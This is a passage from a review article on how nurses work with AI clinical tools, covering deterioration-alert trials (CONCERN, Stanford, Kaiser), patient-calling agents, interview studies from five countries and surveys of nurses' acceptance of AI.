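1. A worried nurse departs from routine. She may take vital signs every two hours when the ward requires them every six, or hold back a heart drug because the patient's pulse is 60 instead of the usual 90.
2. Every hour, the software analyses the past 24 hours of the record, including how often nurses took each measurement and whether they did so at unusual times.
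3. It uses the models that best fit the patient's situation, since frequent measurements mean less in intensive care than on an ordinary ward.
4. It shows a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name on the list that all the unit's nurses and prescribers see when they log in. They can click on it to see which factors produced the score.

The icon doesn't interrupt anyone or require a response, and hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help. The software therefore takes over very little of the nurse's work. It mostly passes her concern on to colleagues, including physicians who might not have acted on a hunch.

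*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 74 hospital units across two health systems. For a year at each site, 37 randomly assigned units showed CONCERN's score and the other 37 continued as usual. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025. In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer events or a shorter stay with the score.

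| Outcome | With the score (33,024 admissions) | Usual care (27,869 admissions) | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.914 (0.902–0.926) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
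| Readmission within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | 0.986 (0.929–1.047) |

The risk of death at any given moment was 35.6% lower with the score, and the risk of sepsis 7.5% lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely. The differences in cardiac arrests and readmissions were not significant.

Some of the published figures are wrong or easy to misread. The preprint reports an 11.2% shorter stay, but a ratio of 0.914 means a stay 8.6% shorter, which matches the difference between the unadjusted averages. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* reports a 12% increase in the number of patients who left hospital alive. This is impossible because more than 91% of patients in the usual-care group did so, and a 12% increase would bring the total above 100%. The figure probably comes from a ratio for how quickly patients went home alive, which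 was 1.116 before adjustment and 1.107 after it.

In each group, the deaths, cardiac arrests, sepsis cases, unplanned transfers and patients discharged alive add up exactly to the number of admissions, so each admission seems to be counted only once, under whatever happened first. A patient who went to intensive care and died there would count as a transfer, not a death. This matters because units with the score transferred more patients.

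The extra transfers are unlikely to explain the whole benefit. At the usual-care rates, the units with the score would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but they had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 additional transferred patients had died later, deaths would still have been lower, provided that patients who first had sepsis or a cardiac arrest died about as often in both groups. However, the preprint's main table does not give the total number of deaths in hospital, which is what most readers will take "in-hospital mortality" to mean.

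The same problem affects NEJM Journal Watch's estimate that hospitals would need to use the score for 250 patients to prevent one death, which is based on the raw death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%. These rates also do not account for differences between the groups. The usual-care group included 12 intensive care units, against nine in the other group, and its patients had somewhat more chronic illness. When Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for both differences, the ratio hardly changed.

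The researchers interpret the extra transfers as a sign that patients were rescued earlier. The lower number of deaths supports this, though some transfers may have been unnecessary. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of such tools, describes an older study of pager alerts that had a similar result on one of its two wards. After the alerts began, that ward had more intensive care transfers and emergency calls, but fewer deaths. There was no difference on the other ward.

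A score that depends on nurses' behaviour can go wrong when that behaviour changes. Nurses might chart differently once they know that software is analysing it, so the researchers had planned to update the model every three months, but an interim check at the first site showed no need to. Staffing could be a bigger problem. A nurse with too many patients may be worried about one of them but have no time for extra measurements, so the icon would stay green. Patients did better on average even though the trial took place during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff, but this doesn't rule out harm on the worst-staffed shifts. Extra entries may also stop being a sign of concern if software begins to chart automatically.

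### An alert that makes nurse and physician confer

Staff often leave an optional alert unanswered. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a trial on general wards, 2,906 admissions triggered an alert, and staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4% of them. These patients had about half as many cardiac arrests as the rest. But the researchers grouped patients by whether staff had responded, so the groups may have differed from the start. The comparison group may also have included patients who had an arrest before anyone could respond, which would make the alert look more effective than it was.

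Stanford's hospital requires a response. Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, set out the plan for its general medicine units. A model from Epic, the company that supplies the hospital's record system, calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 31 measurements. When a patient reaches 65, the nurse and the physician both get an alert. Each checks the patient, and either can call a short meeting, which the hospital calls a huddle. They work through a checklist:

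- why the patient might be deteriorating
- vital signs, breathing, intravenous access and the patient's wishes on resuscitation
- what to change in the patient's care
- what to do if the patient gets worse

The nurse and physician then record what they decided. They can conclude that the alert was wrong, but they have to do so together. This gives the nurse a recognised reason to make a physician stop and talk, which nurses in most hospitals lack. But she has that reason only when there is an alert, and the model misses most of the patients for whom she needs one.

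The hospital had tested the model on 6,232 admissions, 152 of which led to an emergency call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The hospital counted a prediction as useful only if it came 6 to 18 hours before the event, so that staff had time to act. At the chosen threshold, about one in five alerts was correct, and the model caught about one in five events, or roughly 30 of the 152. The designers included the share of correct alerts in the alert itself, but nurses also need to know that the model missed about four in five events, so the absence of an alert means little.

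Gallo, Shieh and colleagues evaluated the system in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), using data on 9,938 patients from 2021 and 2022. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the threshold with those just below it. A patient who reaches a score of 66 is usually much like one who reaches 64, but only the first triggers an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and what follows it.

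The outcome was an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Scoring just above the threshold lowered patients' risk by an estimated 10.4 percentage points. This is a large effect, but the 95% interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very small. The estimate applies only to patients with scores near 65, not to much sicker patients or those the model missed.

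Two parts of this outcome are decisions by staff. If a physician is already at the bedside because of the huddle, nobody may need to call the emergency team, so the outcome can improve even if the patient's condition doesn't. Transfers to intensive care are also hard to interpret. At Stanford, fewer transfers counted as success, while the CONCERN researchers regarded more transfers as a likely reason for fewer deaths. Both could be right, since early treatment can make some transfers unnecessary and early recognition can make others happen sooner, so a hospital can't judge whether its patients are safer from the number of transfers alone.

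### Remote nurses who screen the alerts

In the Advance Alert Monitor programme at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, nurses working remotely receive alerts from a model that predicts patient deterioration. They review the patient's record and pass on the alerts that need attention to the hospital's rapid response team, which then sees the patient with the ward staff.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the programme as it spread through 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. The study compared 15,487 hospital stays in which patients' scores reached the threshold after the programme had started with 28,462 in which scores reached it before their hospital joined. Patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of reaching the threshold (relative risk 0.84, 95% interval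 0.78 to 0.90).

Applying the same threshold to both groups was a good choice because it ensured that the patients compared were ones the model rated as similarly ill. But Kaiser did not randomise the order in which hospitals joined, so other changes over those years could explain part of the difference. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, which compares several deterioration models, counts the programme among the early evidence that such tools can improve outcomes.

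In the worked example earlier, a nurse who checked each alert spared the emergency team most of its false call-outs, but she had to do this while caring for her other patients. Kaiser's remote nurses don't have to leave patients of their own to check alerts. The ward nurse also doesn't see most of the false alerts, which are one cause of alert fatigue. Because she doesn't see the alerts that the remote team dismisses, she is less likely to take the absence of an alert as a judgement about her patient, though she may still assume that someone would have called if something were wrong.

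The arrangement moves decision authority away from the bedside. A remote nurse can dismiss an alert without seeing the patient, and the ward nurse, who might have noticed that he had turned grey, may never learn of the alert. If the patient then dies, the remote nurse may have to answer for dismissing it, and the ward nurse is still accountable for her own assessment. A hospital that copies the design would need to decide in advance what each nurse should check. It would also need to review a sample of dismissed alerts, because no one on the ward can correct a wrong dismissal.

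### Agents that telephone patients

With calling agents, the software acts first and the nurse checks afterwards. In the pre-procedure calls described earlier, a nurse read and signed off the transcript after the patient had already heard the instructions. In the other systems, a nurse can override the software before it affects the patient, but with calling agents the nurse can only phone the patient back to correct a mistake.

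Companies have made much stronger claims than independent researchers have. Hippocratic AI, an American company that sells calling agents to hospitals, reported in 2025 that more than 6,000 licensed clinicians, most of them nurses, had tested its software in over 300,000 calls. It said its latest version was more than 99% accurate. Clinicians played the patients, and the company designed and ran the test. Such a test can find many errors before a product reaches patients, but it can't show how the agent responds to a confused or frightened patient who plays down a symptom, or whether patients do better after the calls.

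The independent evidence is mainly about time. Pinnekamp and colleagues cite a study by Bian and colleagues in which an automated system for following up patients after surgery saved nursing resources, but they point out that it replaced nurses instead of supporting them. The pre-procedure evaluation discussed earlier had no comparison group. El Arab and colleagues found no evaluation of agents in live care that measured deaths or illness.

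Nurses who review only the calls that the agent passes on won't find the patients it misses, though hospitals will be tempted to limit review in this way. If 20 out of 1,000 patients mention something worrying and the agent recognises 18 of them, the nurse sees 18 useful referrals and no mistakes, because the other two calls are classed as routine. Reviewing every call would catch those two but use up much of the time saved. A hospital could instead have nurses listen to a random sample of routine calls, which would at least let it estimate how many patients the agent misses. The nurses would need recordings, because a transcript doesn't capture a patient's breathlessness or hesitation.

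### The model or the routine around it

The five designs give nurses very different roles, and the evidence for each has a different weakness.

| Design | Who sees the output | Who must act | Who can override | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list or drafted assessment (Erasmus MC, KIADEKU) | Ward nurse | Ward nurse | Ward nurse | None in Rotterdam, an earlier period in Munich | 72 of 99 flagged patients without a care plan later got one; wound care took 3.65 minutes longer |
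| Score from nurses' charting (CONCERN) | All nurses and prescribers on the unit | Nobody in particular | Anyone, by not responding | Randomly chosen units without the score | 35.6% lower risk of death, 24.9% higher risk of intensive care transfer |
| Alert with a huddle (Stanford) | Nurse and physician | Both | Both together | Patients just below the threshold | Risk of escalation 10.4 points lower near the threshold |
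| Remote screening (Kaiser Permanente) | Remote nurse | Remote nurse, then the hospital's response team | Remote nurse, before the ward hears | Hospitals not yet in the programme | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days |
| Calling agent | Nurse who reviews the calls | The software, with a nurse for exceptions | Reviewing nurse, after the call | None | No reliable estimate of time saved |

Stanford and Kaiser each introduced a model along with a new way of responding to it, so a fall in deaths afterwards could have any of several causes. The model may have found patients nobody had noticed, the huddle or the remote nurse may have improved care for patients the ward was already worried about, or the training may have made everyone more attentive. Even in the CONCERN trial, where the escalation rules stayed the same, the units with the score also had training sessions, posters and pocket cards.

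Some findings suggest that the response to an alert matters a lot. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. Epic's deterioration index performed worse than NEWS, a simple fixed-rule score. At the high-risk threshold, Epic's index typically gave one hour's warning, while NEWS gave eight. Stanford still reported a large benefit from using Epic's index, though possibly in a different version.

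*Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a 2013 randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were quite specific in identifying patients at high risk of intensive care transfer or death, but sending them to the nurse manager in real time changed neither outcome. A mediocre model appears to have helped patients elsewhere when staff were required to respond, whereas these more specific alerts did not help without an effective response. This strongly suggests that the response matters, but does not establish it, because the hospitals and outcomes differed.

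A better test would vary the model and the response separately. A health system could randomly assign wards to four groups, with either a learned model or a simple score such as NEWS, and with either the usual response or a required huddle. The two scores should trigger the same number of alerts, or the difference might only reflect how often staff went to see a patient. In an invented example, the deaths per 1,000 patients might be:

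| | Usual response | Required huddle |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 10 | 7 |
| Learned model | 9 | 6 |

A trial that compared only the first and last groups would find 40% fewer deaths, and the vendor would probably credit the model. The full table shows that the huddle accounted for three of the four prevented deaths, so the hospital could have had most of the benefit without buying the model. With other numbers, the model might be essential, for example if huddles helped only when they concerned the right patients.

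Such a trial would have to be large, because deaths are rare. Splitting even the 74 units of the CONCERN trial into four groups would leave only 18 or 19 in each. Introducing one component at a time is easier. Stanford planned to alert only physicians at first, then add nurses one unit at a time. Comparing these two stages would show what nurses contribute when the model stays the same. The 2024 evaluation didn't measure this, because it compared patients above and below the threshold.

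Whether nurses should decide or supervise is a separate question. The trial of the two roles outlined earlier could answer it if hospitals ran it on real wards, with the same model, threshold and response team for both roles. Researchers would have to measure deaths, false call-outs and nurses' time. They would also have to check how often staff noticed patients who deteriorated without an alert, because those patients would be harmed if supervising made nurses less watchful.

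## What nurses say in interviews and focus groups

No trial has compared nurses who make decisions with nurses who supervise software, but researchers have asked nurses which role they want and why. Five qualitative studies, from Turkey, Germany, China, the Netherlands and Egypt, provide most of the evidence. In all five, participants generally wanted software to assist them, and they gave similar reasons: they can check the patient themselves, they expect to be blamed if something goes wrong, and the software lacks enough information about the individual patient.

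### Authority and accountability in Istanbul

For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups over Zoom between April and June 2026. The 38 participants worked in intensive care at a private university hospital and a public teaching hospital in Istanbul, and their average age was about 28. Each group spent 60 to 90 minutes on general questions and five scenarios: an AI-assisted decision, a robot that helps with care, authority within the team, a future intensive care unit, and a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation.

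The nurses argued that AI should not make decisions because it cannot bear responsibility for wrong ones. One nurse said that if he followed a recommendation without questioning it and the patient came to harm, "the fault is ours". Another pointed out that nurses question even doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow software blindly. The comparison understates the problem, because a doctor is accountable for the order and the nurse can phone to ask what it means, whereas a nurse who doubts a risk score often has nobody to ask.

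The nurses' argument is sound in principle, but hospitals do separate accountability from authority. In Elish's crumple zone, for example, a person has accountability without authority. The nurses' comments are best read as a demand not to be held accountable for decisions they can't control.

The nurses set firm limits on robots. They said a robot should not give drugs, although one nurse might allow it later under his supervision. They also said it should not enter a patient's room without a nurse, because the patient might be frightened. A nurse in her twenties would not trust AI with children, since the smallest mistake could kill a child. The nurses disagreed about touch. One said that as a patient she would not want a robot to touch her, while another would accept its help with physical care if it asked first and obeyed her answer.

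The nurses welcomed help with documentation, transport, heavy work and even dose calculations. Their openness to help with calculations is surprising, because a wrong dose can harm a patient as badly as a clumsy robot can. They probably accepted it because a nurse can redo the calculation before it affects the patient.

Almost all of these statements are expectations, since 35 of the 38 nurses (92.1%) had never or only rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. The scenario with the misleading recommendation also encouraged caution, and nurses may be reluctant to admit in front of colleagues that they would sometimes follow the software without checking it.

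### When the software does the work

The German study, *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026), interviewed 14 nurses and 11 physicians about agentic AI, which would turn staff into supervisors. The video interviews took place between November 2025 and February 2026 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each. Everyone first heard a standard description of agentic AI. Participants could imagine handing over scheduling, referrals and documentation, but were warier about tasks involving risk or professional judgement. Both professions expected to stay responsible for whatever the software did.

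Physicians and nurses understood that responsibility differently. Physicians spoke more about answering for a bad outcome, while nurses spoke more about spotting and correcting the error. One physician said that "The AI did it, not me" would be no excuse. One nurse expected patients to come to the nurses when AI got something wrong, even if no nurse had made the decision.

The contrast between nurses' concern about extra work and physicians' concern about responsibility rests on selected quotations rather than counts, and physicians complained about checking too. If the contrast is real, a hospital could settle the physicians' concern by writing down who is responsible for what, but the nurses would still have the extra work.

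Mache and colleagues call this extra work "second-order workload", meaning work that comes from supervising the software rather than from the task itself. It includes monitoring the software, correcting its mistakes and stepping in when it can't handle a case. One nurse expected never to feel finished, because the system would keep running in the background after her own tasks were done. Another thought constant checking might replace one kind of overload with another.

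One physician feared slowly losing control over the work, but other participants objected less to supervising the software. They saw it as a changed role that would require new skills, such as recognising when the software had reached its limits. The paper does not report how many people held each view, or how many of them were nurses.

### Routine text and red lines

For *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 nurses from seven hospitals in Jiangsu and Shanghai between January and March 2026, for 30 to 40 minutes each. All of them used language models repeatedly, mostly Doubao and DeepSeek. Nurses needed some familiarity with the models to take part, so the study probably missed many sceptics.

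These nurses were glad to give AI nursing records, handover preparation, protocols and teaching slides, but refused to give it patient assessment, emergency response, risk assessment or emotionally charged conversations. One psychiatric nurse would accept AI as a writing assistant but never as a "judgment assistant". *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, another interview study, found a similar division, in which nurses delegated routine text, treated the result as provisional and made the final decision themselves.

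In practice, text and judgement are hard to keep separate. Some of the Chinese nurses also valued models that picked out the key points about a critically ill patient, and an emergency nurse called the model a "second brain" that helped identify what he might have missed. Choosing the key points is analysis, the second of the four stages in the scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues. A nurse who would never let a model assess her patient may still base her own assessment on facts the model chose.

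Senior nurses worried about their younger colleagues' skills. One intensive care preceptor, a nurse who trains others at work, said that many young nurses now took a problem to AI before checking the guidelines, asking a senior colleague or thinking it through. Bainbridge feared that people would lose practice in this way, and the preceptor believed it was already happening.

Several participants asked who would be responsible if a nurse made an error after following an AI suggestion. *Nurses' Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice*, a review of qualitative studies, found the same uncertainty in six papers. Unofficial use worsens this uncertainty in China, where nurses told Li and colleagues that they used the models privately or during breaks and that their hospitals knowingly ignored this. If something goes wrong, such a nurse can't show that her employer approved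 the tool or trained her to use it, so she is likely to bear most of the blame.

### What the data leave out

The Dutch study, *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care* (Lukkien, Stolwijk and colleagues, 2024), looked at older people's care at home and in institutions. The researchers interviewed 24 professionals by video, for an average of 79 minutes each, between May 2022 and February 2023. Thirteen were nurses, and the rest were care coordinators, data specialists and staff who respond to alarms. The researchers described two imaginary dashboards that collected data from devices in clients' homes. One coloured the data by urgency, and the other also predicted problems such as falls and recommended what to do.

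A nurse gave the clearest example of missing context. An autistic client often withdraws to his room and feels good there. The sensors would correctly show that he was in his room, but the software might wrongly report a risk of loneliness. A caregiver who acted on this by drawing him out would overstimulate him.

Participants also discussed what would make such software responsible to use. Lukkien and colleagues grouped the answers into seven conditions:

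- Staff and clients regularly discuss which data to collect.
- The software points out concerns without making the decision.
- New functions arrive gradually, as users gain trust and experience.
- The software suits the particular client and caregiver.
- Training and design counteract bias and fixation on one solution.
- Caregivers help design the software and can correct it.
- Consulting the software becomes routine, though caregivers may depart from its output for good reason.

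The last condition is in tension with the second. One data specialist wanted to make algorithms impossible to work around. The specialist's organisation required the coordinating practitioner and a manager to discuss every client the algorithm flagged, though caregivers still decided what to do. Like Stanford's huddle, this rule requires a conversation but doesn't dictate the result. But if caregivers must explain themselves to a manager each time, they may find it easier to act than to do nothing, unless managers routinely accept "no action needed" as an answer.

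Sixteen of the 24 participants had a formal role in advancing digitisation at work, and the study was part of a project that was developing a similar dashboard. Participants and researchers therefore had some reason to look for ways to make the software acceptable.

### What Egyptian users found helpful

In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care nurses and surveyed 210, all of whom reported some exposure to AI-related tools. The nurses worked in six hospitals in Beni Suef, Egypt, and the study ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The researchers were interested in missed care, which is nursing that staff omit, delay or only partly complete.

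Thirteen of the 14 interviewees said the tools supported their decisions by confirming their assessments, drawing attention to alerts and organising information. Twelve thought the tools could reduce missed care by giving reminders and taking over repetitive tasks. Several said they felt more confident with the tools but still wanted to make the final decision. One said, "It helps, not decides".

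One nurse described an infusion pump that had detected a dosing mistake and blocked the dose. The researchers acknowledge that a pump with fixed limits is not AI, but the example is relevant to delegation because the pump acted without approval and the nurse was pleased that it did. The Istanbul nurses, however, would not let a robot give a drug. Both reactions make sense if nurses object more to machines that start something than to machines that stop an error. A nurse can usually correct the delay caused by a wrongly blocked dose, but nobody can take back a drug once the patient has it. A single anecdote can't show that nurses have this preference, but researchers could easily test for it.

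The survey had no comparison group without the tools, so it does not show that they reduced missed care. After adjustment for other factors, more experienced nurses reported more missed care, and nurses with a bachelor's degree reported less than those with a technical diploma. AI training and decision-making style had no significant association with missed care in the final analysis, although one table in the paper gives significant associations for both. The table probably contains older results, because the researchers recalculated their scores before the final analysis.

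### Agreement across five countries

| Study | Participants | Experience with the tools | Would hand over | Would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sengul and colleagues | 38 intensive care nurses | 92.1% never or rarely used AI for clinical problems | Documentation, transport, heavy work | Final decisions, giving drugs, reassurance |
| Mache and colleagues | 14 nurses, 11 physicians | Some had used AI, but few anything agentic | Scheduling, referrals, documentation | Decisions with risk or uncertainty |
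| Li and colleagues | 17 nurses | All used language models repeatedly | Routine text, teaching materials | Assessment, emergencies, sensitive conversations |
| Lukkien and colleagues | 13 nurses, 11 other professionals | Varied, and the dashboards were imaginary | Finding patterns in monitoring data | Choosing the care |
| Alanazi and colleagues | 14 interviewed nurses | All reported some use, often of simple devices | Reminders, alerts, organising information | Final decisions, emotional support |

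This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nursing schools and professional codes teach nurses that they remain accountable, so interviewees may be repeating that norm rather than drawing on experience. Much of the wider literature also lacks evidence from experience. In *Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice*, Scott, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that most reviews cover attitudes or readiness rather than what nurses experienced after using AI.

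The Chinese and Egyptian nurses had used some tools and still preferred assistance, which suggests that the preference can last after nurses have used the software. But most of those tools only assisted, so the nurses had little chance to find out whether they would like to supervise.

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* describes something closer to delegation, because its interviewees worked with a language model that answered patients' questions directly. Nurses read the exchanges afterwards, corrected wrong answers and added what was missing. They also had to help patients put their questions to the model. The German participants predicted this kind of second-order workload. One nurse worried that if staff forgot to check, a patient could be left with wrong information.

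### Whether a nurse can check everything

Nurses' ability to check AI output at the bedside is a good reason to have AI assist them only if they have time to check. In *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, nurses said they had to cross-check false alarms and invented references, which tired them and offset some of the time AI saved. An oncology nurse in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* pointed out that nurses must contact the patient after an alert, even though the patient may have no symptoms.

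Checking every AI output can quickly take more time than a nurse has. Suppose a nurse has six patients, and five tools each produce one output per patient per shift. At five minutes each, checking the 30 outputs takes two and a half hours. If she can spare only 15 minutes, she has 30 seconds for each, which is enough to read most outputs but not to examine a patient. If a rule requires her to verify every output, in practice she will end up signing for outputs she hasn't verified.

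Even when a nurse has enough time to check an output, she saves work only if checking it takes less work than producing it. A nurse who was present for a bedside conversation can check a draft note from memory in less time than it takes to write one. But she can find out what a summary of a long chart left out only by reading the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* applies the same test to drafting tools: whether the time saved exceeds the time spent on checking, correcting and handling exceptions.

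The interviewed nurses mostly sorted tasks by risk. Sorting them by how easy they are to check would give a partly different order. A dose calculation is risky but quick to redo. A handover summary looks like routine text, but it is slow to check, and an omission could be as dangerous as a dosing error.

Alerts work differently. A nurse who visits every flagged patient saves no time on those visits, but she learns whom to see first. In the earlier worked example, patients deteriorated on 2% of patient-days, while 14% of alerts were true, so a nurse responding to an alert was seven times as likely to find a deteriorating patient as a nurse visiting a patient at random. Alerts therefore help her even if she verifies every one. But if the hospital also expects her to examine everyone else as thoroughly as before, her workload rises and only the patients benefit.

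Nurses may also overestimate how well they check. An Istanbul nurse said she never applied anything she had not seen for herself. But the Ohio State and hiring experiments suggest that neither having the data on screen nor feeling responsible guarantees a good check. Unlike the participants in those experiments, a ward nurse can go and look at the patient, which is a large advantage. One workable rule would be for nurses to do this only when an output could lead to treatment or delay it, and for someone to review a sample of the other outputs.

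### Blame and context as reasons for assistance

Fear of blame explains why nurses want control, but it does not show that patients are safer when AI only assists. If employers and courts changed who is held responsible for errors, this reason for wanting control would weaken even if patient care stayed the same.

The same fear of blame can also push nurses to comply. A Dutch nurse thought that ignoring the system "could become a difficult story" and wondered whether caregivers would keep the right to see things differently. A nurse with this fear may check the software more carefully, or follow it because the record will then support her. Interviews can't establish which happens more often.

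Sharing responsibility might ease the fear. Another Dutch nurse expected that if all the professionals involved saw the same information, coordinators would no longer feel solely responsible for hard decisions, such as reducing a client's care. But clients could find it harder to contest a reduction backed by the whole team and a dashboard.

The argument about context is stronger, though nurses lack context too. A home care nurse sees a client for a short visit, while sensors record the whole night. Dutch participants said that clients can't always tell caregivers everything relevant and that colleagues describe the same situation differently. One nurse said that a colleague's gut feeling was often right, but that data could now show what was really happening in the client's home.

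Nurses could also give the software some of the context it lacks. One wanted to record that a client refused physiotherapy, so that the system would stop recommending it and look for the next-best option. This takes time and helps only with facts that somebody thought to enter. A lasting preference, such as the autistic client's need to withdraw, is easier to record than a passing sign, such as the colour of a patient's face that morning.

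### Nurses who want more authority

Some nurses expect or hope that AI will give them more autonomy. In *Exploring Nurses' Experiences of Autonomy in Intensive Care Units*, one participant expected AI to "facilitate autonomous decision-making". Others argued for more autonomy in general, without mentioning AI. One foresaw more authority for nurses to make clinical decisions, and another said that intensive care staff were competent in procedures they had no permission to perform. The head of nursing education whom Bienefeld and colleagues interviewed had hoped AI would lead to nurses being allowed to perform such procedures.

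Nurses also differ in how they see the supervising role. In *Leading with AI in critical care nursing*, one nurse described her work with AI as mostly oversight, making sure outputs made sense before she used them. Another said AI enhanced nurses' expertise by flagging problems early and left her more time for patients.

These hopes are compatible with the caution of the nurses in Istanbul, who were defending their authority against software. Nurses who want more authority mainly want physicians and hospital rules to allow them more. The same nurse could use a risk score to persuade a reluctant doctor and still refuse to follow the score over her own judgment.

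There is little evidence of such a gain. Egyptian nurses who described greater autonomy were describing a feeling of confidence, not a new right. None of the five main studies describes a hospital that let nurses start a treatment because they had AI support. If authority and accountability belong together, as the Istanbul nurses argued, nurses who gained the right to start treatment would also be accountable for decisions that physicians now answer for. Researchers could ask nurses whether they would accept this in a specific case, such as giving intravenous fluids when an alert and their own assessment agree.

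## What surveys report about nurses' acceptance

Most of the interviewed nurses wanted software only to assist them, but few surveys have measured how common that preference is. Most surveys measure whether nurses would be willing to use AI at all, and many respondents have never used it at work.

### The models behind the questions

Two general models of how people take up new technology lie behind most of these surveys. According to the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which Fred Davis published in 1989, people intend to use a technology if they think it is useful and easy to use, and what they intend largely determines what they do. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) merges eight earlier theories. Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, set out its four main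 predictors:

- **Performance expectancy** is the belief that the technology will improve one's work, much like TAM's perceived usefulness.
- **Effort expectancy** is the belief that it will be easy to use.
- **Social influence** is the effect of what colleagues and managers expect.
- **Facilitating conditions** are the equipment, training and support that the organisation provides.

Researchers who apply the model to AI often add trust and perceived risk, because a wrong recommendation can harm a patient and users can rarely see how the software reached it. Neither model has a construct for decision authority or accountability, so a nurse can get a high acceptance score without being asked whether the software should advise her or act by itself.

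*Attitudes, Perceptions, and Factors Influencing the Adoption of AI in Health Care* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a typical questionnaire, given to 1,714 nurses and 991 physicians in China. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement about usefulness was that medical AI can improve the respondent's efficiency, and one about social influence was that colleagues are actively using it. Researchers then combine the answers for each construct, such as usefulness, into a score. A nurse who answers 4, 4, 5 and 3 to the four statements on usefulness has a total of 16 and an average of 4.

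One survey item about intention reads "I am willing to use medical AI to assist me in my work". Agreeing with it shows that a nurse accepts assistance from AI, but not whether she would supervise software that acts by default.

### Reading a path coefficient

Researchers next estimate how strongly the scores are related. They express this as a path coefficient, which is the expected difference in one score when another is one unit higher and the remaining scores in the model are equal. Most papers standardise the coefficient by measuring both differences in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread.

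For *The role of digital literacy and ethical awareness in nurses’ acceptance*, Awad, Awad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 350 of the 1,500 nurses at an Egyptian hospital between March and December 2025. They measured digital literacy (skill with digital tools and information), awareness of ethical issues in AI, and acceptance of AI. Digital literacy was positively associated with acceptance, with a coefficient of 0.29.

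Acceptance scores ranged from 16 to 80 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If two nurses are equally aware of ethical issues but one is a standard deviation higher in digital literacy, her acceptance score should be about 1.5 points higher (0.29 × 5.2). Raising one or two of her sixteen answers by a single step would add the same amount.

Nurses with higher digital literacy also tended to have greater ethical awareness (0.46), and those with greater ethical awareness tended to be more accepting of AI (0.28). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.13, so the total effect is 0.42, or about 2.2 points. Awad and colleagues conclude that training in both digital skills and ethics may help nurses accept AI. But they measured everything at the same time, so the order is an assumption. In their discussion, they also suggest the reverse, that nurses who accept AI are more likely to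 develop ethical awareness, which then improves their digital literacy.

The paper calls the average acceptance score of 47.1 moderate. Since the middle of the scale is 48, the average nurse was almost exactly neutral. On the four questions about intention, the average answer was 2.8 out of 5, slightly closer to "unlikely" than to "likely". The survey covered nurses at one hospital who were convenient to recruit. The paper also gives two different averages for ethical awareness, 41.7 and 42.5, without explaining why.

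### What goes with willingness

The Chinese survey is much larger. Between 73% and 80% of the nurses agreed with each of the four statements about intention. Although 80% were optimistic about medical AI, only 17% had used it.

The coefficients from Dai and colleagues' survey for ease of use (0.440) and usefulness (0.292) cannot be compared directly because they are not standardised. The survey asked two questions about ease of use and four about usefulness, and Dai and colleagues appear to have added up the answers for each. Assuming they did, the table converts their coefficients to a common scale, which shows the expected change in a nurse's average intention, from 1 to 5, if she answers one step higher on every statement about a predictor. The other column gives the simple correlations that Dingel and colleagues found when they pooled 17 studies of 3,871 health practitioners and students.

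| Predictor | Pooled correlation with intention, Dingel and colleagues | Change in Chinese nurses' intention, calculated from Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.66 | +0.29 |
| Ease of use | 0.55 | +0.22 |
| Social influence | 0.66 | +0.07 |
| Facilitating conditions | 0.66 | +0.12 |
| Trust | 0.73 | Not measured |
| Perceived risk | −0.21 | −0.05 |

The columns differ partly because the Chinese coefficients control for the other predictors and the correlations do not. Nurses whose colleagues use AI also tend to find it useful, so social influence explains little more once usefulness is in the model.

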